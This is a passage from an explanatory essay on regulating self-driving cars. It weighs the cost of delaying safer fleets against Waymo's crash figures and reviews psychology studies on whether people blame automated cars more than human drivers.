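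However, officials who delay safer cars also have time to think, and they can foresee that people will die as a result. Foot's distinction between harming people and failing to help them gives the officials some defence, since they would only be allowing drivers to go on killing people, while the company's cars would kill people themselves. But on Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had about 19 serious crashes for each one its cars had. Anyone who uses the distinction to justify keeping those cars off the road would have to think that a serious crash involving one of them is more than 19 times as bad as one involving only human drivers. Few people would think that, particularly since other drivers cause many of the crashes involving Waymo's cars.

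The argument about delay applies only when making a rule more defensible would take time. A company can often change the weights in a cost formula through an update, without taking its cars off the road. Suppose a fleet is five times as safe as human drivers, but its software needlessly shifts risk from passengers to cyclists. The fleet's average safety is a good reason to let it drive, but the company couldn't use it to justify the uncorrected formula to a cyclist, because the alternative is the same fleet with a fairer formula rather than human drivers.

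### Do people judge machines more strictly?

Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, says in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected self-driving cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting" deaths caused by human drivers. Psychologists have tested for this double standard, and whether people apply it seems to depend on what they are judging.

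In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues published two online experiments with 316 participants, who read about a runaway train in a mine. Either a repairman or a repair robot could divert it from four miners towards one. Participants expected the robot, more than the man, to sacrifice the one miner, and blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. They blamed the man more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, although most thought diverting it was permissible. If the same applies to traffic, people may blame a self-driving car that brakes and stays in its lane more than a human driver who does the same, at least when swerving would have saved more people.

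Maike Mayer, Axel Buchner and Raoul Bell (2023) found a more general bias. They asked people to rate how morally acceptable actions were in road-accident dilemmas where either a person or a self-driving car was driving. Participants preferred actions that spared more lives, whoever was driving, but they rated each action as less acceptable when the car had chosen it. Describing the car in more human terms narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Differences in planning or responsibility can't easily explain why the description mattered, because it changed neither.

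People may also blame a self-driving car that did nothing wrong. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025), people held a self-driving car's maker more liable than a human driver for a crash that someone else had caused, apparently because the automation led them to imagine how the car might have avoided it. Waymo may face this reaction in cases like the one in Dallas. But Edmond Awad, who led the Moral Machine study, and colleagues reported in 2020 that people blame the human driver more than the automated car when the two share control and both make a mistake.

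Peng Liu and colleagues (2019) found that people would tolerate self-driving cars if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes are just above that range, at about 5.6 times as safe. The IIHS comparison of all police-reportable crashes is below it, at about 3 times.

Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) trace part of the demand to people's belief that they drive better than average. Most of them can't be much better than average, but some are. A sober, attentive driver who crashes 70 percent less often than average would take on extra risk by switching to a self-driving car that crashes only 50 percent less often. This person has a good reason to keep driving, but no reason to object if someone who drives worse than the car switches, since that makes the road safer for both of them.

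A regulator can use the public's demand for cars five times as safe as human drivers to predict which cars people will accept. But requiring that level of safety before allowing cars on the road could do harm through delay, like the law that Bonnefon and colleagues warned about. Suppose a council turns away a fleet three times as safe as its city's drivers because residents want one five times as safe. Until a better fleet arrives, the council gives up the chance to prevent two thirds of the injuries those drivers cause.
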